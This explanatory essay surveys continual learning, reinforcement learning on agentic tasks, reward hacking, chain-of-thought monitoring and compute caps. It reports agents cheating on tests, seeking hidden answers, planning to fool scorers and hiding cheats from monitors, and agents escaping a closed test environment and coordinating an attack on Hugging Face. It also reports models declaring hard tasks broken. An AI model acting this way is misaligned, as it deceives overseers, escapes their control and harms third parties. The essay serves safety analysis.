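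A second test shows how imprecise the model's edits could be. Fan and colleagues damaged a copy of the model so badly that it solved none of the test problems, then asked the original to repair it. The original found the damaged part and raised the copy's accuracy to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% before the damage. But it also changed 19 undamaged parts. Keeping only the change to the damaged part raised accuracy to 55.0%.

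Each session took a few hours on a single graphics chip, so the method greatly reduces the computing needed to change a model's weights. But it doesn't supply the missing signal, because the model relied on problems with known answers.

### Harmless training can undo safety training

Further training can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Alssum and colleagues studied this in fine-tuning services, where a provider trains a custom model on data a customer uploads. They first taught LLaMA2-7B to refuse harmful requests, using 10,000 examples, some of which were harmless requests that sounded dangerous. They then trained it on ordinary tasks and measured how often it answered harmful requests from three standard collections.

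After training on 5,000 maths problems, a model answered 66.0% of them. Further training on harmless material reduced this to 46.4% when the material was computer code, and to 6.2% when the model was trained to tell good film reviews from bad.

They then tried methods designed to prevent forgetting. Learning without Forgetting penalises the model if its internal response to the new material moves away from the original safe model's. Dark Experience Replay stores a small set of safety examples with the scores the safe model gave to each possible next token, and penalises the model for departing from those scores.

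| Training method | Harmful requests answered after maths | Maths score | Harmful requests answered after code | Code score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7% | 20.4% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| Dark Experience Replay | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |

Dark Experience Replay worked best overall, with only 250 stored examples for the maths task. When Alssum and colleagues mixed harmful examples into the maths data, making up 30% of it, the model still answered only 4.8% of harmful requests, compared with 59.9% for Learning without Forgetting. But the model also became too cautious, which customers would notice. In a test with 10% harmful data, it refused 14.4% of harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous, against 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning.

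A system that learns continually would go through many rounds of training. Bach and colleagues came closer to this by training three models, with 4 to 8 billion weights each, on their sequence of four harmless tasks. They suspected that some examples did much more damage than others. Their method calculates how strongly each example would change the weights, then trains only on the 20% of examples closest to the middle of the range. It leaves out many examples that require a very short answer, which conflicts with the longer replies the model has learned to give.

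This cut the average share of successful attacks across the four stages from 36.7% to 10.2% on Qwen2.5 and from 44.2% to 18.3% on LLaMA-3.1. Training on a random fifth of the examples lowered Qwen2.5's rate only to 31.1%, so most of the benefit came from the choice of examples rather than their smaller number. Elastic weight consolidation helped Qwen2.5 but lowered LLaMA-3.1's rate only to 40.2%.

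The method adds 51% to the computation. Even if that applied to all of a developer's training, the delay would be less than two months at the growth rates assumed earlier. The larger problem is that the method only partly works. Before any of this training, attacks on the same benchmark succeeded only 2.1% of the time on Qwen2.5 and 3.2% on LLaMA-3.1. Four rounds are also very few compared with the roughly 1,750 a year that a model would go through if it updated every five hours, as Cursor's does.

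A developer that tests each version and discards the unsafe ones can easily miss the change, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan fine-tuned two small models on 6,000 answers to medical questions. When all the answers were correct, the share of harmful requests that Llama 3.1 8B refused fell by 19 percentage points. For Qwen3.5-9B, it fell by 31 points with step-by-step reasoning turned off and by nine points with it on, though the nine-point fall could have been chance. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons and used only 35 harmful requests, so the exact figures are uncertain.

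In the main experiment, Kaplan replaced some of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones. When three-quarters of the answers were harmful, Qwen with reasoning on seemed no more likely to seek unnecessary resources or influence than a version trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, the same weights gave the safe answer 30 points less often. A company that tested the model only with reasoning on would have approved it, and a customer who turned reasoning off to save money would have got the unsafe behaviour.

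Small changes are also hard to detect quickly. The smallest fall the 35-question test could reliably detect was 11 to 23 points, and halving that would take four times as many questions. If a company compared each version only with the one before, refusals could fall by a point at a time without the test ever detecting it. Comparing every version with the original release would catch a slow decline, but only once the total fall was large enough to measure.

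### Caution or difficulty?

Safety does not appear to be the main reason for the freeze, because developers have released other products that weaken safety training. Companies sell fine-tuning services, although researchers had shown by 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data could make a model less safe. They have also added lasting memory to their chatbots, and stored lessons nearly halved the refusal rate for harmful requests in at least one coding agent. Cursor goes further and updates its model's weights based on how people use it. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, Google's Jeff Dean has mentioned Titans as something the company could add to future Gemini models.

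Some evidence suggests that developers have been cautious. OpenAI's promise not to train on business customers' content prevents its models from learning from much useful experience, although it protects privacy more than safety. Rules for systems that change after approval may also discourage some companies from using continual learning. In a 2026 survey, one AI safety researcher thought laboratories had held back because they can't know what users will write and so can't control what the model will become.

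That worry is also commercial, because training that weakens a model's refusals could also weaken its coding ability. The freeze therefore looks more like a by-product of problems developers are trying to solve than a restriction they have chosen to defend. If so, a method that protects safety training, such as Dark Experience Replay, would make a continually learning model safer but would also remove one of the reasons not to release one.

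### When might it arrive?

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said in December 2025 that continual learning would probably have a satisfying solution in 2026. By late November 2026 no such solution had appeared, at least for learning in the weights. Fan and colleagues still described the normal language model as one that developers train once and freeze. Memory and written skills had spread widely, but the best system in Continual Learning Bench in spring 2026 missed about three-quarters of the possible improvement. Douglas's forecast looks wrong, though he could argue about what counts as satisfying.

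Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar forecast in February 2026, that skills and context would prove good enough and that this would be clear within the year. The benchmark is also evidence against his forecast, but weaker evidence, because models have improved since the spring.

Dwarkesh Patel applied a much stricter standard in June 2025, when he gave 2032 as his median date for AI that learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does. For example, after six months an AI video editor would have to understand his channel and audience as well as a human editor would. That December he predicted that laboratories would release something in 2026 that they called continual learning, but that reaching the human level could take another five to ten years. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had said in October that it would take about a decade to fix the faults of current agents,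 including their inability to learn continually.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, replied to Patel that he saw a 50% chance by the end of 2028. He expects AI to become superhuman at programming first and then speed up the research needed to solve continual learning. He and Patel therefore disagree mainly about the order of events. If Kokotajlo is right, developers will first give up the ban on self-improvement, which will then help them unfreeze the weights.

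In the 2026 survey, AI safety researchers considered agents that update during use, learn new abilities efficiently and don't forget old ones. Five of the seven who answered put the chance of widespread use within three years below 50%, and three of those put it below 30%. But four of six thought it more likely than not that the first AI able to do most of the world's paid work would learn continually.

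Only nine people allowed the organisers to publish their answers, and the organisers call it a low-effort survey. Even if the seven forecasters had been a random sample of AI safety researchers, the share of the field below 50% could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 96%. Their estimates on each forecasting question also spanned 70 percentage points. The definition may explain some of the spread, since according to two comments it seemed to require changes to the weights. One respondent gave widespread use a 40% chance, but would have given 65% to working prototypes held back from wide release by cost, reliability or security.

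## Why did developers turn to reinforcement learning on agentic tasks, and what followed?

Developers have kept weights frozen partly because nobody had a good way to unfreeze them. They gave up the restriction to imitation training much faster, because they found an alternative that worked and that customers would pay for.

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model it had trained with reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought, or intermediate reasoning, before answering. OpenAI showed that o1's scores on a mathematics competition kept rising as it trained the model for longer and let it write more reasoning per question, but it did not publish the training method.

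The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own training method in January 2025. It took a base model that had learned to predict text, gave it problems whose answers a computer could check, and rewarded correct answers. This stage used no human examples of reasoning, yet the resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition. DeepSeek later said that turning its base model into the finished version, R1, cost $294,000, about 5% of the roughly $5.6 million it had reported for training the base model.

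Developers then applied the same idea to tasks that involve using tools. In February 2025 OpenAI released deep research, an agent trained on tasks that require a web browser. In May it released Codex, a coding agent trained on real programming tasks in which the model ran tests repeatedly until they passed. The model now received a reward only at the end of a long series of actions.

### One training step

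Suppose the task is to fix a bug in a code repository. The training software runs eight copies of a model, each with the same instructions and its own copy of the repository. A model chooses each token partly at random, so the attempts differ. The software then runs a set of tests on each attempt and gives it a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail.

Say two attempts pass. DeepSeek's method, called group relative policy optimization, scores each attempt against the rest of its group:

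weight of an attempt = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

The mean is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success gets a weight of (1 − 0.25)/0.43 = +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.43 = −0.58. The software then makes the model more likely to produce the tokens in the two successful attempts and less likely to produce those in the six failures. It limits how much one step can change the model, then repeats the process with the updated model and new tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their exact formulas, so theirs may differ.

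The method can take the model beyond its human examples because nobody has to show the model how to fix the bug. But every action in a passing attempt gets the same credit. If one of the two successes repaired the bug and the other tampered with the tests, both get +1.73.

A success also counts for more when it is rare:

| Successes out of eight | Weight of each success | Weight of each failure |
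|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 0 | none | 0 |

This matters most when a task is impossible because a file is missing or a test is broken. The model learns nothing from such a task if all eight attempts fail. But if it succeeds in one attempt by cheating, that attempt is the only success in the group and gets the largest weight in the table, so cheating is the only thing the model can learn from an impossible task.

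### Longer tasks and more revenue

The most widely quoted measure of what developers gained comes from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has a model attempt each task six times and fits a curve to the results. The curve has roughly this form:

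chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. If b were 1, a model with a horizon of 12 hours would succeed on 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can run unattended. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

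Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a horizon of about 30 seconds, and GPT-4 had a horizon of four minutes. The horizon then rose to 40 minutes for o1, three hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts the growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since.

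Companies pay for these programming skills. Anthropic said that its coding agent, Claude Code, reached $1 billion in annualised revenue in November 2025, six months after general release, and more than $2.5 billion by February 2026. Cursor had passed $2 billion by May. Not all of this revenue depends on agentic reinforcement learning, because customers also pay for the product around the model. But an agent that couldn't work on a task for more than ten minutes would be hard to sell to an engineering department.

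Developers also use these agents themselves. A heavily redacted METR study from November 2026 suggests AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If that is even roughly right, a company without good coding agents loses customers and falls behind in research.

Spending on training environments has grown accordingly. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. By June 2026, Patel said the laboratories were spending billions of dollars. People still do much of the work by hand, such as building convincing copies of Slack or Gmail. Patel expects coding agents to take over this work, and rebuilding a complex application is also good programming practice for the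 model. The change would also give AI systems a larger part in training their successors, so giving up one restriction makes it easier to give up another.

### How far the gains reach

An attempt at a long task might run to 100,000 tokens, but the pass-or-fail score at the end supplies at most one bit of information (0.81 bits on average at a 25% success rate). In pretraining, the model gets a correct answer to learn from at every token. Reinforcement learning can still be worthwhile, because one bit about whether a program works may matter far more to a customer than many bits about which word comes next. But it uses a lot of compute for each bit, and more as tasks get longer.

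Performance also levels off as computation increases. In 2025, Devvrit Khatri and colleagues at Meta and several universities used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time to study this relationship. They found that performance followed an S-shaped curve, and that the choice of method affected how high it rose before levelling off.

*METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027 for a related reason. When reinforcement learning takes up 5% of a training budget, a developer can multiply that spending by ten without raising the total much. Once it takes up half, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. The slowdown wasn't obvious by 20 November 2026, when METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

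The same update found much less progress on judgement. METR had models design new evaluations for AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A computer can't easily check either kind of work, so developers have had less opportunity to train models for it. This is what one would expect if skills learned from automatic scores transferred only partly to other work.

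Time horizons hide this weakness because METR's original tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. METR likens its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. It also found that agents did much worse when people judged their work as a whole. The essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the gap is widening. It finds that the length of real research tasks AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

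There is some evidence, though, that training helps with more than tidy programming problems. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, tests agents on freelance projects of the kind people post on Upwork, which are messier than METR's tasks. The best agent completed 2.5% of them acceptably in autumn 2025, and a year later the best ones completed about a fifth, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*.

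The sceptics may therefore be right that this training won't produce general intelligence by itself, but that gives developers no reason to stop, because the software market alone is large enough to pay for it.

### What staying with imitation would cost

Developers gave up the restriction against rewarding a model for the outcome of long tasks. They still begin with imitation, since pretraining supplies most of a model's knowledge, but they now follow it with reinforcement learning.

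METR's figures allow a rough estimate of how far behind a developer would have fallen by refusing to use reinforcement learning on agentic tasks. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours was 180 times that of GPT-4, which was released in March 2023 without this kind of training. At the old rate of threefold growth a year, an increase of that size takes ln(180)/ln(3) = 4.7 years, so a developer would have reached 12 hours in late 2027. Opus 4.6 reached it about 22 months earlier. METR's margin of error for Opus 4.6 runs from about five to 66 hours, so the gap could be anywhere from 12 to 40 months.

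This estimate probably overstates the lag, because it credits reinforcement learning with all the acceleration since 2024, some of which came from larger budgets and better software around the models. It also applies only to programming. Even a third of the 22 months would be longer than the two to four months that separated the leading American companies in spring 2026, and the lag would grow each year that unrestricted developers improved faster. A company that had stayed with imitation alone would have dropped out of the market for coding agents.

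Imitation keeps a model fairly close to human behaviour, including useful habits such as giving up, asking for help and feeling that some shortcuts are off limits. A reward for outcomes favours whatever scores. For a while, developers kept a partial link between the two. When they trained chatbots on human preferences, they usually subtracted a penalty from the reward:

adjusted reward = reward − β × divergence from the original model

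The divergence measures how differently the trained model and the original would continue the same text, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalized. With a high β, the model can improve only by behaving in ways its imitation training already made fairly likely. DeepSeek's published method still included a version of this penalty. In March 2025, researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University left it out of their recipe, DAPO, arguing that a model learning to reason at length will move far from the original anyway, so the limit is unnecessary. This was a reasonable engineering choice, but it also removed the last term in the training objective that tied the model to human text.

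### Eleven hours or 270?

By June 2026, cheating had become common enough to spoil the measurement of time horizons. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model obtained hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

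METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but it also calculated the horizon in two other ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. The estimates differ so much because only a few tasks distinguish the strongest models from one another. METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 take a person eight hours or longer. When a model cheats on several of those, excluding those attempts removes most of the evidence about long tasks. Cotra (2026) adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR often has to guess how long people would need for the longest tasks. METR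 treats any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable, so the two higher figures are weak evidence of the model's ability.

Even the lowest figure is hard to interpret. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to complete it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. For a customer, though, a program that only appears to work is a failure. METR concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond its rivals and could not fully automate AI research.

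It also warns that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the high rate may partly result from the test's instructions. METR did this work under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve what METR published, although METR says it changed none of its conclusions.

### The Hugging Face incident

A month later, cheating by OpenAI's agents extended beyond the test. OpenAI was measuring several models' cybersecurity skills with some of its usual safeguards turned off, in an environment that was supposed to be closed off from the internet. The agents found a way out and, without being told to, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*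 (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot".

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' records for the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, each meant to work alone, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board. About 700 took part in the attack. Some refused, and a few wrote that it was unethical, but over 90% of those active on the board while the attack was growing joined in.

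The agents were trying to pass their test, and many had already worked out how to produce the answers without doing the tasks. They had concluded from a published description of the test that the automatic scorer would also check how they got each answer, so they looked for information about the scorer that would help them fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

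OpenAI traces part of this behaviour to training. It reviewed old records and found that complex forms of cheating had become more common over a training run that contributed to the main model. In one task, an agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent got access to the original, copied it into its submission and received a high reward, so the training update made similar behaviour more likely.

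Impossible tasks also contributed. According to OpenAI's technical report, a training task in May depended on a file the agent could not reach. The agent left a note asking whether any other agent had the file, which was the first post on an earlier message board. The July test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the July board.

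All this is consistent with the arithmetic of the training step, which gives the largest weight to an attempt that cheats on an impossible task when no other attempt does. It doesn't prove that outcome rewards caused the attack. OpenAI says only that the rewarded cheating may have contributed, and it has no otherwise identical model trained without those rewards for comparison. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and did not investigate the training runs. The Decoder reported that METR has since called for investigations to establish whether misbehaviour like this can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs.

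There were other causes as well. OpenAI had let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, and those that did were more likely to join the message board. It had also trained its models to persist and work together, both of which customers want. In later tests, adding the instructions and software used in its commercial products reduced attempts to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This result is more reassuring about the products than about the model, since it shows that a model that training had made willing to cheat could still behave much better in a different setting.

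Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that the incident at OpenAI should not be treated as one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents have happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. Amodei heads Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, and might have been expected to blame OpenAI alone, which makes his admission more credible. OpenAI paused some of its training after the incident and has since changed what it rewards.

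### Keeping the reasoning readable

Investigators could work out the agents' motives because the agents had written them down. One wrote, in clipped but understandable English, "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary." Working out motives this way depends on another restriction, that the developer keeps the chain of thought readable and does not reward or punish the model for what it contains.

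OpenAI adopted this restriction when it launched o1. It explained in September 2024 that it could not train the chain of thought to comply with its policies or please users if it wanted to use that reasoning to see what the model was doing. It also hid the raw reasoning from users, partly to stop competitors from learning from it. An experiment OpenAI published in March 2025 supports the restriction. When the company penalised a coding model each time a monitor found an intention to cheat in its reasoning, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it.

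Outcome rewards can also make reasoning harder to read without anyone intending it. The reward depends on the answer, so the reasoning can drift into any form that leads to a correct one. R1-Zero mixed languages within a single chain of thought. DeepSeek corrected this in R1 by adding a small reward for keeping to one language, and reported that performance fell slightly. That loss was small compared with the gain in readability, but the correction meant rewarding the chain of thought directly. Rewarding its language is much safer than rewarding its content, because a model can't hide a plan just by writing it in consistent English. DeepSeek also avoided using neural networks as judges when it trained R1-Zero, because a model can learn to fool them.

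So far OpenAI appears to have kept its restriction. In June 2026 METR credited the company with not training against the chain of thought, and took GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour as a reassuring sign that worse tendencies would also have shown up. The July transcripts are further evidence. At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied expressed an interest in altering the record of their actions to deceive the automatic scorer, but they showed no such interest in altering their reasoning, which a scorer with the full transcript could have read.

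The incident has made the restriction both more valuable and harder to keep. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of the chain of thought in all training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It believes its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. But those monitors also keep producing examples of bad reasoning, which an engineer would need to train that reasoning away. OpenAI is also expanding its use of graders that assess how a model completed a task. Graders that look only at the model's actions put no direct pressure on the chain of thought, but any that also read the reasoning may teach the model to write something more acceptable.

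Mantas Mazeika, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, told IT Brew that training may already be accidentally teaching models to hide their tracks from monitors. If a developer discards the attempts a monitor flags and trains the model on the rest, any cheating left in the training data will be cheating the monitor missed.

### Would better graders solve the problem?

Many engineers would reply that reward hacking is a bug in the environment that developers can fix. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the hacks it has seen. It is also training models to report broken tasks, ask for clarification or stop. In the earlier example, if seven attempts at an impossible task fail and the eighth correctly reports that the task is broken, the report now gets the +2.65 weight that the cheat used to get.

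This is a good idea, and it addresses a cause the incident exposed. But it requires knowing which tasks are impossible. OpenAI can say that none of its models has solved those 198 tasks, but that does not prove the tasks are impossible. If the grader is too lenient, a model will learn to declare hard tasks broken, much as Cursor's Composer learned to ask questions instead of risking an edit.

Graders also have to be very good at catching cheats on tasks where honest work rarely succeeds. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of completing a task honestly, while a cheat always produces the right output and the grader catches 90% of cheats. If success scores 1 and a caught cheat scores 0, cheating earns an average reward of 0.10 and honesty earns 0.05. The developer can reverse this by scoring a caught cheat −0.2, which lowers the average for cheating to 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = −0.08. But the penalty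 also increases the reward for hiding a cheat from 1 to 1.2.

Deciding what counts as a cheat is also difficult. OpenAI points out that finding a hidden shortcut is sometimes what an intelligent agent should do. For example, a programmer who solves a problem quickly with an existing library has done well, unless the task was to write that library.

Still, results from late 2026 suggest that training choices make a large difference. In December, Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched a set of tests that includes one for reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios across 11 environments, with every variant repeated five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

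OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed 0.8% of the tests, the lowest rate of any model. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives further results, which can be set beside those from CheatBench, the Center for AI Safety's own test:

| Developer | Gray Swan's test | CheatBench |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.1% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 11% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| xAI | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) | 78% (Grok) |
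| Google | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 75% (Gemini) |

In both tests, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated much less than Grok or Gemini. The developers of these models all use reinforcement learning, so it doesn't inevitably lead to frequent cheating. OpenAI's improvement is also striking, because METR had found record levels of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol only six months earlier.

The two tests agree less about how much cheating is left. Opus 5.5 cheated almost three times as often on CheatBench as on the other test. The next most honest model on CheatBench, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, cheated 39% of the time, so any OpenAI model in that comparison must have cheated at least that often, though GPT-6.2 Astra may not have been included. Mazeika says that an instruction such as "Do your own work" sometimes helps, which again suggests that a model's cheating rate depends heavily on the situation. Both tests also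 tempt models deliberately, so neither measures how often models cheat in ordinary use.

The reply is therefore right about the crude cheats that developers know how to look for. It is a much weaker argument that outcome rewards have become safe, because better graders and better concealment would both lower the scores. METR said in June that it might worry more about a future model that showed far fewer faults, since the model might have learned to evade detection. GPT-5.6 Sol had already shown considerable awareness of being tested. Developers can partly guard against such evasion by keeping some tests and monitors entirely out of training, so that no model is rewarded for getting past them.

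## Can limits on size and training data survive the returns to scale?

Developers can also restrict pretraining, which builds the model that reinforcement learning later refines, by capping the computation used or by removing dangerous text from the training data. Competition discourages both restrictions, since larger training runs on more text have produced better models for years. But a cap on size puts a developer at a far greater disadvantage than a filter does.

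### What ten times the computation buys

Developers measure training in operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. Each weight takes part in about six operations for every token, so

operations = 6 × weights × tokens

Training a model with 70 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes about 8.4 × 10^23 operations.

A scaling law is a formula that relates this number to performance. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, fitted one to 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. For models from the same developer and period, the law is roughly

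ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log10(operations)

where y is the share of questions a model answers correctly. Suppose a model scores 50%, which makes the left side zero. Ten times the computation adds 0.79, which raises the score to 69%. Another tenfold increase raises it to 83%, and a third to 91%. Each step costs ten times as much as the last and gains fewer points, but a company can estimate the gain before it spends the money. The estimate holds only on average. Even after Mertens and colleagues allowed for developer and date, some models used their computation more than 40 times as efficiently as others.

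A limit on the number of weights alone would be easy to get around, because a developer could keep that number fixed and train on more text. Researchers have also revised the best balance between weights and text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the exponents from a 2020 study by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, which imply that a developer with ten times the computation should use 5.4 times as many weights but only 1.9 times as much text. DeepMind's Chinchilla study corrected this in 2022 and found that the two should grow equally, each by a factor of about 3.2.

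Companies with many users have another reason to keep their models small, because small models are cheaper to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that spending 10 to 100 times as much computation on training can make a model ten times cheaper to run. A model can therefore stay fairly small while its training run becomes enormous, so a useful cap has to limit the number of operations used in training.

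### How fast the inputs are growing

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation used to train notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year, and faster for the best models. Mertens and colleagues found nearly 5,000-fold growth in less than three years among the top-scoring models in their data. That figure is probably too high for the true frontier, because their best early model is Llama 2 70B. The comparison must be missing GPT-4, which was already available.

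Money and chips limit how long scaling can continue. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) put annual investment in AI at hundreds of billions of dollars. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that releasing a model a hundred times larger every two years would require computing capacity to grow tenfold each year, which he considers unrealistic. He thinks one every three years might be feasible, though that would still require nearly fivefold growth each year.

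Estimates of gains in algorithmic efficiency vary much more. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites studies in which the computation needed for a given capability falls by threefold to 60-fold a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), at the lower end, found that the requirement halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, or 2.7-fold a year, with a margin of error from 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. Mertens and colleagues' estimate of the progress shared by all developers works out at a little over threefold a year.

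The price of using a model at a given level of performance has fallen even faster, by 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the test, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. But this drop also reflects cheaper chips, changes in what companies charge and the extra training that makes small models cheap to run, so it greatly overstates how quickly a cap on training would weaken.

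### Thresholds and caps

The laws in force allow training runs of any size, as long as developers meet certain duties above a threshold. Under the EU AI Act, a developer whose model takes more than 10^25 operations to train must assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and requires large developers to publish a safety framework.

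Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposes that developers report any model trained with more than 10^25 operations and that governments forbid any above 10^27. No known model had reached 10^27 when he published the proposal in March 2025, so the cap would not have constrained developers at first. He would also limit systems to 10^20 operations a second, which by his figures is roughly what 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can do. This speed limit covers the computation a model uses after release, which the training cap does not.

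He would enforce the limits through the chips. Only a few companies make them, and they could build in hardware that shuts a chip down when its licence for a certain number of operations runs out.

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an international ban on training above a threshold but doesn't settle on a number. States would move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory. He focuses on training because it may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a handful can run the finished model. Once a dangerous model exists, a state can't prove to its rivals that it has deleted every copy.

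### A fixed cap weakens every year

As algorithms improve, developers can fit more capability under the same cap. The time this takes follows the same logic as the delay formula:

years = ln(operations needed today / cap) / ln(yearly gain in efficiency)

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 5 × 10^26 operations today and the cap is 10^25. Developers need a 50-fold gain in efficiency to reach that capability within the cap. If efficiency triples every year, that takes ln(50)/ln(3) ≈ 3.6 years.

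| Yearly gain in efficiency | Where the rate comes from | Years until the capability fits under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, very small training runs | 9.3 |
| 2.1-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated to large runs | 5.3 |
| 2.7-fold | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 4.0 |
| 3-fold | Lowest rate Barnett cites | 3.6 |
| 6-fold | Near the top of the margin of error for the 2.7-fold estimate | 2.2 |
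| 60-fold | Highest rate Barnett cites | 1.0 |

Aguirre concedes in a footnote that a cap would not stay useful for very long if the computation needed for the most capable systems fell as fast as it has for image recognition, which has needed 2.5 times less each year. He therefore wants governments to be able to adjust the cap. But lowering a cap is likely to meet more resistance than setting one, because it would forbid companies to repeat training runs that were legal the year before.

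Barnett would also lower the threshold, and would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more efficient. He thinks governments would need such restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months. Otherwise, developers could eventually train a dangerous model on a group of chips too small to monitor, or even on a single consumer graphics card. The number of researchers who can advance the frontier is still fairly small, so they would be easier to track. That advantage would disappear if AI systems could do the research, so a size cap depends partly on the ban on self-improvement.

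### Do small training runs share the gains?

The table assumes each rate applies equally to training runs of every size. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) makes the same assumption in estimating progress, and says there are too few frontier models of very different sizes to test it.

Gundlach and colleagues tested the main inventions of the past decade by adding them to small networks and removing them. Most helped only a little. In very small training runs, the combined efficiency gain was less than 100-fold, even with published estimates for inventions they had not tested. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

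Much of the gap comes from the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. An LSTM needed about eight times as much computation as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that the advantage had grown to about 350-fold at 2023 computing budgets. If future inventions also help more at larger scales, a cap would slow the gains that weaken it. Researchers limited to small runs might not notice which inventions were worth having.

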